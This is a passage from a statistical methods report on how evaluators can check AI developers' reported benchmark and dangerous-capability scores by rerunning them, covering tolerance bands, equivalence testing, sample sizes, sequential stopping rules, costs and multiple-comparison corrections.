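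The reproducibility limit applies to two results from different laboratories. Its standard deviation also includes lasting differences between laboratories, which organisers estimate by sending identical samples to many laboratories. For AI evaluations, these differences would include the effects of hardware, number formats, time limits and the provider's software.

In their coding-agent experiment, Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 items, which gives a repeatability limit of 4.2 points. If laboratories also differed from one another with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the combined standard deviation would be √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points, and the reproducibility limit would be 7 points.

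These limits keep an evaluator from raising an alarm over ordinary variation. But two results within the limit have only passed a difference test, and the limit grows with the noise. On the 40-item test with v = 1/6, one run has a standard deviation of 6.5 points and the repeatability limit is 18 points. A developer could get a wider band by publishing a smaller test. Reports are also hard to confirm when the limit is used as the band in an equivalence test. If each party makes one run, only about a quarter of honest reruns would pass, whatever the size of the test.

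The choice of band should account for differences between laboratories, because extra attempts do not remove them. If honest laboratories typically differ by 3 points, reruns judged against a band of ±2 points will contradict many accurate reports once the tests are large enough. An evaluator who needs a band that narrow has to standardise the hardware and settings first.

### Bands based on a decision

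The tolerance band can depend on how far the reported score is from a threshold in the developer's safety policy. Suppose the policy requires extra safeguards once a model solves 50% of a hacking test, and the developer reports 30%. If the true rate is 40%, the policy still does not require the extra safeguards. If the developer had reported 48%, an error of 2 points could change what the policy requires.

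This links the tolerance to a consequence, unlike a tolerance based on convention or noise. But a developer far from the threshold could misreport a score by 15 points and still have it confirmed. That is fine if the score is used only for the policy, but customers and researchers may use it for other purposes. If only the threshold matters, an evaluator can test the rerun's success rate against it directly, as with the upper bounds for tiny tests, without asking whether the two scores agree.

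Instead, a customer can often set the band by working out how many extra failures would make it choose another model. If a company handles 10,000 requests a day, a true drop of 1 point means 100 more failures a day, each of which takes a known amount of staff time to fix. The band may well be 2 points for one company and 10 for another.

### The rule for generic drugs

The best-known equivalence band applies to generic drugs. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency generally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average absorption to the original's to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. The rule covers both the total amount of the drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration there.

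The width reflects a medical judgement that, for most drugs, a difference of about 20% in exposure does not matter to patients. The limits of 0.8 and 1.25 are symmetrical as ratios, since 1/0.8 is 1.25, so it makes no difference which drug is divided by which. A generic measured at 80% of the original's exposure would fail, because half of its interval would lie below the lower limit.

Regulators also adjust the band. For drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous, the European agency narrows it to between 90% and about 111%. For drugs whose peak concentration varies a lot within the same patient, the agency widens it to as much as about 70% to 143%, but the measured ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%. Regulators therefore allow for noise up to a cap, after deciding what would harm patients.

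AI evaluators can borrow that order of reasoning more safely than the numbers, because the numbers rest on a judgement about doses that does not apply to test scores. The next table shows what each basis would imply for a reported score of 30%, assuming that a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the larger test and 6.5 points on the smaller one.

| Basis for the band | 500-item coding test | 40-item test |
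|---|---|---|
| Convention of 5 points | −5 to +5 | −5 to +5 |
| Repeatability limit | −4.2 to +4.2 | −18 to +18 |
| Reproducibility limit, if laboratories differ by 2 points | −7 to +7 | −19 to +19 |
| Safeguards required at 50% | Below +20 | Below +20 |
| Generic-drug ratio | −6 to +7.5 | −6 to +7.5 |

To set the tolerance band, an evaluator should start with the smallest discrepancy that would change a decision, then check that honest laboratories can agree that closely. Where a score has many uses and nobody can name a specific decision, ±5 points is a defensible default for scores in the middle of the range, although its only justification is that people recognise it.

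### Why percentage points mislead near zero

If a developer reports that a model succeeds in 1% of attempts at a dangerous task, a tolerance band of ±5 percentage points would count a rerun result of 6% as confirmation, even though that rate is six times as high. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success if the rate is 1%, and about a 95% chance if it is 6%.

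A ratio of success rates handles this case but fails when scores are high. For a reported score of 90%, the generic-drug limits would run from 72% to above 100%, so a rerun could fall within the band even if the failure rate nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%.

Odds avoid both problems. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 20% has odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is the rerun's odds divided by the reported odds. If an evaluator counts failures instead of successes, the ratio becomes its reciprocal, and a band from 0.8 to 1.25 stays the same.

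| Reported score | Band of ±5 points | Band of ±5% of the score | Odds ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% to 6% | 0.95% to 1.05% | 0.80% to 1.25% |
| 30% | 25% to 35% | 28.5% to 31.5% | 25.5% to 34.9% |
| 50% | 45% to 55% | 47.5% to 52.5% | 44.4% to 55.6% |
| 90% | 85% to 95% | 85.5% to 94.5% | 87.8% to 91.8% |

For scores in the middle of the range, this odds band is almost the same as ±5 points. Near 0% and 100% it is much narrower, so showing agreement takes far more data. Suppose both parties find 10 successes in 1,000 attempts. The 90% interval for the difference between their scores is ±0.7 points, well inside a band of ±5. But the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.48 to 2.1, so even these identical scores are not enough to show agreement within a factor of two. If either party has no successes, the ordinary odds ratio is zero or undefined.

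Odds ratios are useful when the success rate is low but not zero and the harm grows with the number of successes, as with repeated attacks. Percentage points are better when the harm depends on the number of extra failures per hundred tasks. At extremely low rates, a ratio can make a trivial difference look large, since 0.05% is five times 0.01% but both may be harmless. An evaluator could allow for this by fixing a rule in advance, for example that the two rates must either be within a factor of two of each other or both be below 0.5%.

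### When only one direction is dangerous

A band need not be symmetrical. Lakens gives an example with limits of −0.2 and +0.4, and notes that a researcher can drop one limit and run only one of the two tests. Medical researchers do this in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. A customer could use the same test to check that a model is no more than 5 points worse than advertised.

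For a dangerous capability, an understated score is usually the more worrying error. If the developer reports 30% and the true rate is 50%, a regulator may allow the release of a model that needed stronger safeguards, whereas if the true rate is 10%, the likely result is some unnecessary caution. The developer may also have a commercial reason to report a low figure. Both considerations favour a tight upper limit, such as +3 or +5 points, and a loose lower limit or none. Dropping the lower limit also reduces by more than a quarter the number of attempts needed for a good chance of passing.

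A one-sided limit can give a different verdict on 12 against 7 than a symmetrical band. With a band of ±10 points, the rerun is inconclusive. If the evaluator had set only an upper limit of +5 points, the test would give (5 + 12.5)/9.4 = 1.86 and a p-value of 0.03, and the rerun would confirm that the developer had not understated the success rate by more than 5 points.

But the evaluator's 7 might be low because of a degraded copy of the model, a missing tool or a short time limit. With no lower limit, every such fault makes the report easier to confirm. If all 40 attempts crashed, giving 0 successes, the 90% interval would run from about −42 to −18 points, and the developer would pass more easily than with a working rerun. Drug regulators face a related problem in non-inferiority trials, since a badly run trial can make a poor drug look as good as an effective one. They therefore want evidence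 of assay sensitivity, which is the trial's ability to detect a difference.

An asymmetric band also conflicts with the National Academies' principle that if A replicates B, then B replicates A. With limits of −20 and +5 percentage points, a report of 30% and a rerun of 20% could agree, while a report of 20% and a rerun of 30% could not. This objection matters little where understating the score is worse than overstating it. But the developer may use the same score to advertise the model, and then overstatement matters too.

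The better reason to keep a lower limit, even a loose one, is that the rerun may be broken. With limits of −10 and +5, for example, an evaluator whose rerun scores more than 10 points below the reported score has to check the setup before declaring that the developer fully reported the danger.

### Bands chosen after the fact

An evaluator who picks the tolerance band after seeing the data may be able to choose the verdict, because they could defend bands of very different widths. Suppose the report is 300 of 1,000 and the rerun is 250 of 1,000. The 90% interval for the difference, rerun minus report, runs from −8.3 to −1.7 points. The rerun confirms the report with a band of ±10 points, is inconclusive with ±5, and contradicts the report with ±1.5.

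Published results show the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions. Eight of the models had average scores within 3 points of one another. All 28 pairs among those eight were equivalent with a band of ±5 points, but only 24 were with a band of ±3 points.

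The simplest remedy is to publish the band and the formula for the standard error, with a date, before the rerun, since a convenient choice of formula can also change the verdict. Iyer and colleagues and Aledhari and colleagues both report specifying ±5 points in advance. Neither paper derives that width from a decision, so setting it early prevented them from choosing a band to fit the result but did not show that 5 points was the right tolerance.

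If nobody fixed a band, the evaluator can report the smallest one that the data support. For a symmetrical band, this is the size of the difference between the two scores plus 1.645 standard errors. It is 3.9 points for scores of 300 and 295 out of 1,000, and 27.9 points for scores of 12 and 7 out of 40. Readers can then compare it with the largest difference they would accept.

In their October study of model-based graders, Zhang and Yang fixed their prompts, settings and analysis scripts in advance, but not an equivalence band. In one experiment, they gave the old and new versions of a grader the same facts about each research proposal to see whether this would narrow the gap between the two versions' scores. The gap changed by 0.06 standard deviations, and the 90% interval ruled out a change of 0.143 or more.

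They call such figures exclusion bounds. Because the bounds came from the data, they explicitly avoid claiming equivalence. They treated a result as inconclusive when its bound was wider than any reasonable tolerance. In one replication, they could rule out only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more. An evaluator with 12 against 7 should likewise write that the rerun rules out a true discrepancy of more than 28 points, a bound too wide to confirm the reported score.

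Evaluators can also combine the two remedies. Iyer and colleagues report both the verdict for their chosen band and the smallest whole-number band that would have passed, which was 4 points for the match with GPT-5.2 and 7 for the near-match with Opus 4.6.

### Small tests that can never pass

Another objection is that equivalence tests are useless for small evaluations. On 40 items with v = 1/6 and one attempt per item on each side, the 90% interval extends 15 points to each side of the discrepancy, so the rerun cannot confirm the score within ±10 points even if both parties report 12 successes. Even on the 500-item coding test, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, only about half of honest single reruns would confirm a score within ±5 points.

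For the 40-item test, a band wide enough to give an 80% chance of passing would be no use to a regulator or a customer. It would have to be about ±27 points, so a report of 30% would count as confirmed for any true rate between 3% and 57%. Lakens suggests a similar approach for psychologists who have no theoretical or practical basis for a band. They can use the smallest effect that they have enough power to detect with the participants they can afford. He offers this as a way to get started in a field where few theories predict the size of an effect.

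One attempt at each of 40 items cannot confirm a score to within 5 points. Precision also depends on how much outcomes vary between attempts at the same item. In the function-calling evaluation with 150 short items, the score from one run of Llama 3.3 70B had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The 90% interval for the difference between two such runs is ±1.6 points, so nearly every honest rerun would fall within a band of ±5 points. Where outcomes vary more, the parties can narrow the interval by making more attempts at the same items.

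An evaluator can check whether a planned rerun could confirm the report before spending anything, by estimating s and comparing 1.645 × s with half the band's width. If 1.645 × s is larger, the rerun cannot confirm the report, whatever its score. It could still contradict a badly wrong report. For example, 0 successes against a reported 12 would lie outside a band of ±10 even on 40 items.

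## How many repeated attempts per item are needed?

If a planned rerun is too imprecise to confirm or contradict a score, the evaluator can make more attempts at each item. The number needed depends on the within-item variance v, the number of items n, the smallest discrepancy worth detecting, and the desired probability of detecting it.

### Deriving the number

Suppose both parties make K attempts at each of the same n items. The discrepancy then has a standard error of s = √(2v/(nK)). A test at the 5% level flags a discrepancy when it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true discrepancy is d, the observed one lands above d − 0.84s in 80% of reruns. For 80% power, that point has to reach the threshold, so d must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × s, or 2.80 standard errors. Solving for K gives

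K = 2v(z₁ + z₂)² / (n d²)

where z₁ is 1.96 for the 5% level, z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, and d is a fraction (0.10 for 10 points). With 40 items and a v of 1/6, finding a discrepancy of 10 points takes 7 attempts per item on each side, and finding 5 points takes 27.

Confirming agreement takes slightly more attempts. In an equivalence test, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed discrepancy and must fit inside the tolerance band. If the true discrepancy is zero, the observed discrepancy stays within 1.28 standard errors of zero in 80% of reruns. The band's half-width therefore must be 1.645 + 1.28, or 2.93, standard errors. On the 40-item test, this requires 8 attempts per item for a band of ±10 points and 29 for ±5.

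| Items | Find 10 points | Confirm within ±10 | Find 5 points | Confirm within ±5 | Find 2 points | Confirm within ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 29 | 105 | 115 | 655 | 714 |
| 40 | 7 | 8 | 27 | 29 | 164 | 179 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 33 | 36 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 15 |

These figures are attempts per item on each side, assuming v = 1/6. Halving the discrepancy to be detected quadruples the attempts needed. Apart from rounding, each party needs a total of about 262 attempts to detect a 10-point discrepancy and 1,047 to detect a 5-point one, whether it spreads them over 10 items or 500.

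The required number of attempts, K, is proportional to v, and 1/6 is a cautious value of v for a test on which the model scores 30%. Wang's rule of thumb puts v at about 0.105 for that score, which lowers K from 7 to 5 and from 27 to 17. If v is 0.08, K falls to 4 and 13.

The equivalence figures assume perfect agreement, so they are too low if the true scores differ. If the true discrepancy is 2 points, only 3 points separate it from the edge of a ±5-point band, and the 40-item test needs 58 attempts per item instead of 29.

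### The original report sets a limit

The evaluator can choose only its own number of attempts. If the developer made K₁ attempts per item and the evaluator makes K₂, the smallest detectable discrepancy is

2.80 × √(v(1/K₁ + 1/K₂)/n)

As K₂ grows, its term shrinks toward zero, but the developer's term does not change. If the developer made one attempt at each of 40 items and v is 1/6, the smallest detectable discrepancy stays at about 18 points or more, however many attempts the rerun includes. The 90% interval for the discrepancy is also never narrower than ±10.6 points, so even a rerun with unlimited attempts that matched the reported score exactly could not confirm it to within ±10 points.

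| Developer's attempts per item | Smallest detectable discrepancy, equal rerun | Smallest detectable discrepancy, unlimited rerun | Rerun attempts per item to find 10 points | Rerun attempts per item to find 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6 points | 18.1 points | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 | 18.1 | 12.8 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 18 | Impossible |
| 7 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 7 | Impossible |
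| 10 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 5 | Impossible |
| 27 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4 | 26 |

In the example of 12 against 7, the developer made one attempt per item. With a v of 0.08, the limit is 12.5 points, the same as the observed discrepancy. If an evaluator responded to the inconclusive result by making hundreds more attempts, they would measure the model's current success rate very precisely but would still be comparing it with the developer's single noisy run.

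The number of attempts a developer makes therefore limits how small a discrepancy an evaluator can find. For a discrepancy of a given size, the developer must make more than half the attempts per item that the equal-sided formula requires of each side, and the closer the developer is to that minimum, the more attempts the evaluator needs. On the 40-item test, if the developer made 14 attempts per item, the evaluator would need about 200 to find a 5-point discrepancy. An equal split minimises the combined number of attempts. If each attempt costs the evaluator four times as much as it costs the developer, the total cost is lowest when the developer makes twice as many attempts as the evaluator.

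A developer should choose the smallest discrepancy that would matter to users of the score, run enough attempts to detect it, and publish K₁ and the outcome of each attempt. It could also state the limit, which is 2.8 times the standard error for benchmark accuracy. For a coding agent whose score on 500 items has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, a report based on one run has a limit of 4.2 points.

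A developer that published only one run can make more attempts later if it kept the same model version and setup. The evaluator then checks the new average instead of the old score.

### Why a comparison of two models needs more data

Miller gives a more general formula for comparing two models, A and B:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (ω² + v_A/K_A + v_B/K_B) / d²

The extra term ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' success probabilities varies from item to item. It matters because another sample of items could have favoured the other model.

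In his example, 198 items have a v of 1/6 for both models and an ω² of 1/9. Going from 1 to 10 attempts per item lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (His stated assumptions, a variance of 1/12 for each model's success probabilities and a correlation of 0.5, actually give an ω² of 1/12. The figures would then be 12.9 and 6.8.)

A rerun on the same items has no ω² term, because it doesn't sample new ones. With the same 198 items, the smallest detectable discrepancy falls from 11.5 points with one attempt per item to 3.6 with ten. In Miller's example, which includes that term, the detectable difference never falls below 6.6 points, no matter how many attempts each item gets.

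### Published run counts for agents

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs per agent are needed to tell two agents apart with 80% power at the 5% significance level. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. A 1-point difference takes 8 runs per agent for the least variable configuration they measured (standard deviation 0.7 points) and 51 for the most variable (1.8 points).

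Although they compared different agents, their formula suits a rerun on the same items. They measured the noise by repeating the same 500 items, so the variance of one run is v/n. Substituting v/n into the formula for K gives the same counts.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) report larger numbers in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They studied "agent evolution", in which software repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, skills or tools and keeps the versions that score higher. In 171 results from nine papers on such methods, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results came with a variance estimate. Zeng and colleagues then ran seven methods many times to find how many runs a margin of that size requires.

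| Benchmark | Runs per method to find 3.4 points | Runs if each evolved agent is evaluated many times |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 10 | 5 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 19 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 23 | 3 |

For a quarter of the published results, the margin was 1.2 points or less, and finding 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs.

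These counts do not apply directly to a rerun, because each run of a method produces a different agent and the counts include the differences between those agents. A rerun checks one fixed agent, so only the evaluation noise matters. On the 53 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zeng and colleagues used for testing, the median noise was 3.5 to 4.0 points per run, depending on the model, which implies a v of about 0.065 to 0.085. With that much noise, each party needs 17 to 22 runs to detect a difference of 3.4 points, 8 to 11 runs for 5 points, and 2 or 3 runs for 10 points.

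### Estimating v from a pilot

An evaluator who has no item-level results from the developer can estimate v from a pilot, a small preliminary run with repeated attempts. On the 40-item test, two attempts per item are enough for a rough plan. If v is 1/6, about 13 items, give or take 3, will have one success and one failure. The estimate of v therefore has a typical error of about 21%, and so does the planned number of attempts. If 7 attempts per item are needed, the evaluator could easily plan anywhere from 4 to 10.

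Even if no outcome changes in the pilot, v may be above zero. By the same calculation that gives an upper bound after a run of failures, 40 unchanged items are compatible with up to 7.2% of outcomes changing, or a v of 0.036. Finding a 5-point discrepancy could then take 6 attempts per item rather than one.

For larger tests, Abbas and colleagues describe the pilot they used for inspect_evals, which makes 10 attempts at each of 100 random items. If success probabilities are evenly spread, this estimates v to within about 6%. They then choose K by Miller's rule, adding attempts until v/K is much smaller than the between-item variance. After that, more attempts would barely improve the score's precision.

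That rule suits a claim about general ability but stops too early for a rerun, where the between-item variance cancels. If difficulty is evenly spread, ten attempts per item reduce v/K to a fifth of the between-item variance, and an evaluator might reasonably stop there. But on 40 items, ten attempts on each side can detect only discrepancies of 8 points or more, and further attempts would lower that threshold.

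### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that discrepancies follow a bell curve and that the evaluator knows v. Neither assumption is safe with few attempts.

If a developer reported 0 of 10 on a cyber range and the model's true success rate in that evaluation was zero, the smallest discrepancy a ten-attempt rerun can detect is 44 percentage points by the formula. It is 58 points with Fisher's exact test, as the earlier comparison showed, and about 48 with Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian interval.

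Another mistake is to estimate the noise from only a few run totals. By Bjarnason and colleagues' formula, two runs on each side are enough to detect a 5-point difference when the standard deviation is 1.5 points. If the evaluator knew that standard deviation, the power would be about 92%. An evaluator who estimates it from the four totals has to use a t-test, whose threshold with so little data is 4.30 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the power drops to about 45%. Estimating v from item-level results avoids most of this loss.

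For small designs, an evaluator can replace the formula with a simulation:

1. Fit a distribution of success probabilities to the pilot, such as a beta distribution, and draw a probability for each item.
2. Simulate the developer's and the evaluator's attempts with the same probabilities, and apply the exact test planned for the real data, including its estimate of v. Over thousands of repetitions, the share of flagged reruns is the false alarm rate.
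3. Lower the evaluator's probabilities until the average falls by the discrepancy of interest, and repeat. The share of flagged reruns is now the power.
4. Change the number of attempts until both rates are acceptable.

If a simulation uses each item's pilot success rate as its true probability, the model will look too consistent. With two attempts per item, many uncertain items show two successes or two failures. The simulation would treat these items as certain, and its v would on average be only half the true value.

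The evaluator also has to decide how the simulated drop is spread across items. On 40 items, a 5-point drop could mean that the model now always fails two items it used to always solve, or that every item has become slightly harder. Simulating both is useful because a missing tool would probably cause the first pattern and a degraded copy of the model the second.

### More attempts where outcomes vary

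Giving every item the same number of attempts wastes effort on items that the model always solves or always fails. The standard remedy is Neyman allocation, which gives each item attempts in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the item's success rate. Items with success rates of 50%, 90% and 99% would get attempts in a ratio of about 5:3:1.

The gain from perfect allocation depends on how the items' success probabilities are distributed. If they are evenly spread, perfect allocation lowers the variance by only 7%. If they cluster near 0 and 1, as in Wang's pattern, it lowers the variance by 28% at an average score of 30%.

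Evaluators do not know each item's success probability in advance, so they must use some attempts to estimate it. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes making a few attempts at every item and then dividing the rest according to each item's observed standard deviation. This is risky when the pilot is very short. With two pilot attempts, an item with a 10% success rate has an 82% chance of giving the same result both times, in which case its estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no more attempts.

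Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, divide attempts among items using a hierarchical Bayesian model that shares information between items, so an item with only failures keeps some estimated variance. Every item also gets at least one attempt after the pilot. They tested the method on 107 combinations of model and benchmark, using success rates estimated from 1,024 attempts per item. On average, the variance was 12.8% lower than with equal allocation when the budget was 8 attempts per item, and 33.6% lower when it was 64. Perfect knowledge of the success rates would have lowered it by about 60%. The method did worse than equal allocation in only one combination, by at most 2.4%.

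Averaging the pilot attempts with the later ones would bias the score when the pilot results determine how many later attempts are run. Suppose an item has a 30% success rate, and the evaluator adds eight attempts if two pilot attempts disagree but only one if they agree. Two failures are more common than two successes, and one extra attempt does little to offset either, so the item's score would average 26% instead of 30%. Shen and colleagues avoid this by calculating separate scores for the pilot and later attempts, then combining them with weights fixed in advance.

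In a rerun, the evaluator can use the developer's item-level results to decide how many attempts to make at each item, with more for items on which the developer's outcomes were mixed. Because the evaluator's score uses only new attempts, it remains unbiased even if the setup has changed. The evaluator should still attempt every item at least twice so that it can estimate the noise, and should average within each item before averaging across items.

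Repeated attempts are unnecessary when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, because the evaluator can read the chance of a correct answer directly from them. Miller points out that this eliminates the within-item variance. This method does not work for models that reason before answering.

### Stopping early

An evaluator who pays for every attempt would like to stop as soon as the result is clear. Repeating an ordinary test as attempts accumulate raises the false alarm rate, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 14% with five equally spaced looks and about 19% with ten. If the evaluator plans five looks in advance, raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors at every look keeps the overall rate at 5%.

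Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets the evaluator check the results after every attempt. It compares two specific success rates, such as the reported 30% and a suspected 17.5%. The evaluator divides the probability of the results so far at a 17.5% success rate by their probability at 30%, and updates this ratio after each attempt. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.58, and each failure multiplies it by 1.18. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the evaluator stops and flags the report if the ratio reaches 16, or stops in favour of 30% if it falls to 0.21.

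A one-sided test with a fixed number of attempts needs about 74 to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 17.5%. Wald's sequential test needs about 29 on average if the true rate is 30%, and about 46 if it is 17.5%. Wald's stopping limits are approximate, but the false alarm rate cannot exceed 1/16, or 6.25%.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether a change has made an AI agent worse, and allows "inconclusive" as a verdict. Bhardwaj expects the test to reduce the number of trials by about half in general, and reports a 78% reduction in the paper's experiments.

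For a rerun, the test has three drawbacks. It treats the reported 30% as exact, which is reasonable only if the developer made many attempts. It treats all attempts as independent, with the same chance of success, so it loses the precision that comes from using the same items. And a result in favour of 30% over 17.5% does not show that the true rate is within 5 points of 30%.

### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

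Newer methods, called anytime-valid, let an evaluator check the results as often as it likes and stop for any reason. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simple one for deciding whether a self-modifying agent's change is a real improvement. Like McNemar's test, it uses the items on which two runs disagree, but it treats them as a betting game.

For a rerun, the evaluator starts the game with one unit of money and bets half of the current total that the next disagreement will be a loss, meaning an item that only the developer's run solved. A loss multiplies the money by 1.5, and a gain, an item that only the rerun solved, multiplies it by 0.5. If nothing has changed, each disagreement is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every disagreement, and stop and flag the report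 at 20 units, with a false alarm rate of no more than 5%. To test for changes in both directions, the evaluator can play two games, one betting on losses and one on gains, and flag the report if either reaches 40 units.

This freedom reduces power. With a half-money bet, reaching 20 units takes at least eight losses, even with no gains, and the 6-to-1 split from the 40-item example yields only 5.7. The bet grows in the long run only if more than 63% of disagreements are losses. Kübler and colleagues' smallest detected drop, 453 losses against 395 gains, had a one-sided p-value of 0.025, but on those counts even the best bet size, chosen with hindsight, would have turned one unit into only 7.3. ZayxShawn notes that the guarantee covers false alarms but not power, so an evaluator who runs out of budget below the threshold has learned little.

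Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* that methods treating items as a random stream can raise false alarms on a fixed test. Suppose a harmless change in setup makes the model lose eight items in the first half of a test and gain eight in the second. The total is unchanged, but the betting game reaches 25.6 units halfway through, so the evaluator stops and reports a drop.

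Their own method therefore checks results only after complete runs. It can test whether a difference exceeds a chosen margin, and it leaves a comparison unresolved when the evidence is too weak. On the mathematics test GSM8K, it settled 41 of 45 comparisons among ten models after two runs.

That speed depends on the items within a run being independent. If evaluators cannot assume this, Gao and colleagues recommend treating each run as a single observation. By their formula, establishing a 10-point difference then takes at least 60 complete runs, which few evaluators could afford for an agent. They also caution that different random seeds do not make runs independent if the runs share a cache or the provider's servers are in the same state.

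To confirm a score, an evaluator can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. The evaluator can stop when the current interval for the discrepancy lies entirely inside or entirely outside the tolerance band. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) constructs such sequences for a single model's score and uses earlier models' results on the same questions to choose which question to ask next.

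The UK AI Security Institute's optstop uses only the width of the interval to decide when to stop, with a default target of 5 points. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested it on nine evaluations of about 200 items with 10 attempts each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the average score changed by only 0.6 points.

Those savings do not carry over to a same-item rerun. For pass-or-fail items, optstop estimates the success rate on a wider population of items, and in some of the tests it stopped after 54 to 142 attempts, before trying all 200 items. If an evaluator compares such a score with a developer's full run, the difference depends partly on which items happened to be tried. The tool also guarantees the width of its intervals but not how often they contain the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about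 80% of the time. An evaluator could use optstop to decide when to stop an exploratory run, but not to decide whether a rerun confirms the reported score.

### What an agentic rerun costs

Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment can be used to estimate how many tokens repeated attempts require. Its 120 runs of 500 items used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million per run and 426,000 per attempt. The per-attempt figure is larger than the models' context windows, so it must include text that was processed again at each step.

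Prices vary far more than token counts. Bhardwaj assumes that a complex run of a frontier agent costs $5 to $15. His own 7,605 trials, which were much simpler, cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. The next table uses his assumed range and 426,000 tokens per attempt, and covers only the evaluator's attempts. The developer has to make the same number.

| Rerun | Attempts | Tokens | Cost at $5 to $15 per attempt |
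|---|---|---|---|
| 40 items, to find 10 points | 280 | 0.12 billion | $1,400 to $4,200 |
| 40 items, to find 5 points | 1,080 | 0.46 billion | $5,400 to $16,200 |
| 500 coding items, to find 5 points | 1,000 | 0.43 billion | $5,000 to $15,000 |
| 500 coding items, to find 2 points | 4,500 | 1.9 billion | $22,500 to $67,500 |
| 500 coding items, to find 1 point | 18,000 | 7.7 billion | $90,000 to $270,000 |

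The dollar figures are probably too high for a typical coding agent. They imply $12 to $35 per million tokens, and providers often charge less for text that a model has already read. An evaluator running an open-weight model on its own hardware would pay far less. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours on A100 GPUs for the 80 runs they hosted themselves, or about 44 hours per run. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, nine runs would cost about $800.

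A realistic rerun of a coding agent, with two runs of 500 items and a tolerance band of ±5 points, would therefore cost between about $200 and $15,000, depending mainly on the model. Tests of dangerous capabilities can be more expensive despite having fewer items. Ten attempts at one of the UK institute's cyber ranges, at up to 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens, more than twice as many as those two coding runs.

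## What if many results are rerun, or the reported one was the best of several?

An evaluator who reruns twenty scores from a developer's release report and tests each at the 5% level will probably flag at least one, even if every score is sound. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

### Holm's correction

The simplest remedy, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, the evaluator flags a score only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and sometimes flags more:

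1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18, and so on.
3. Flag each score whose p-value is below its threshold, and stop at the first one that is not.

Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.03. The first two are below their thresholds of 0.0025 and 0.0026. The third is above its threshold of 0.0028, so the evaluator flags two scores and stops.

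Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to all 36 pairs among nine models on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although the simple formula gives each an uncorrected p-value below 0.03. He stresses that the correction must cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. An evaluator who reruns twenty scores and publishes the three largest discrepancies must therefore correct for all twenty.

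The correction also misses more real discrepancies. If one of twenty scores is wrong by an amount that a single uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time, a test at Holm's first threshold detects it only about 41% of the time. To restore 80% power for a 10-point discrepancy on the 40-item test, with v = 1/6, each party needs 13 attempts per item instead of 7.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Holm's correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged scores. In the example above, it would also flag the third score if all the remaining p-values were above 0.05. The procedure is strict enough for deciding which logs to read, but an evaluator should use Holm's correction before publicly disputing a developer's score.

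An evaluator who claims that all twenty scores in a report lie within their tolerance bands doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because every equivalence test has to succeed. But even if all twenty scores are sound, and each has an independent 80% chance of passing, they will all pass only about 1% of the time.

### Testing the whole set

Twenty small discrepancies can together be strong evidence even if none stands out. Three simple tests can detect this. Two of them use z, which is a discrepancy divided by its standard error.

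The combined z is the sum of the z-values divided by the square root of their number, so it detects a shift in one direction. The chi-square test adds up the squares of the z-values. If nothing has changed, the sum should be about equal to the number of reruns, and a much larger sum means the discrepancies are more scattered than chance would make them. The sign test only counts how many reruns scored below the reported figure. If 9 of 10 did, the p-value is the probability that at least 9 of 10 coin tosses land the same way, which is 22/1,024, or about 0.02.

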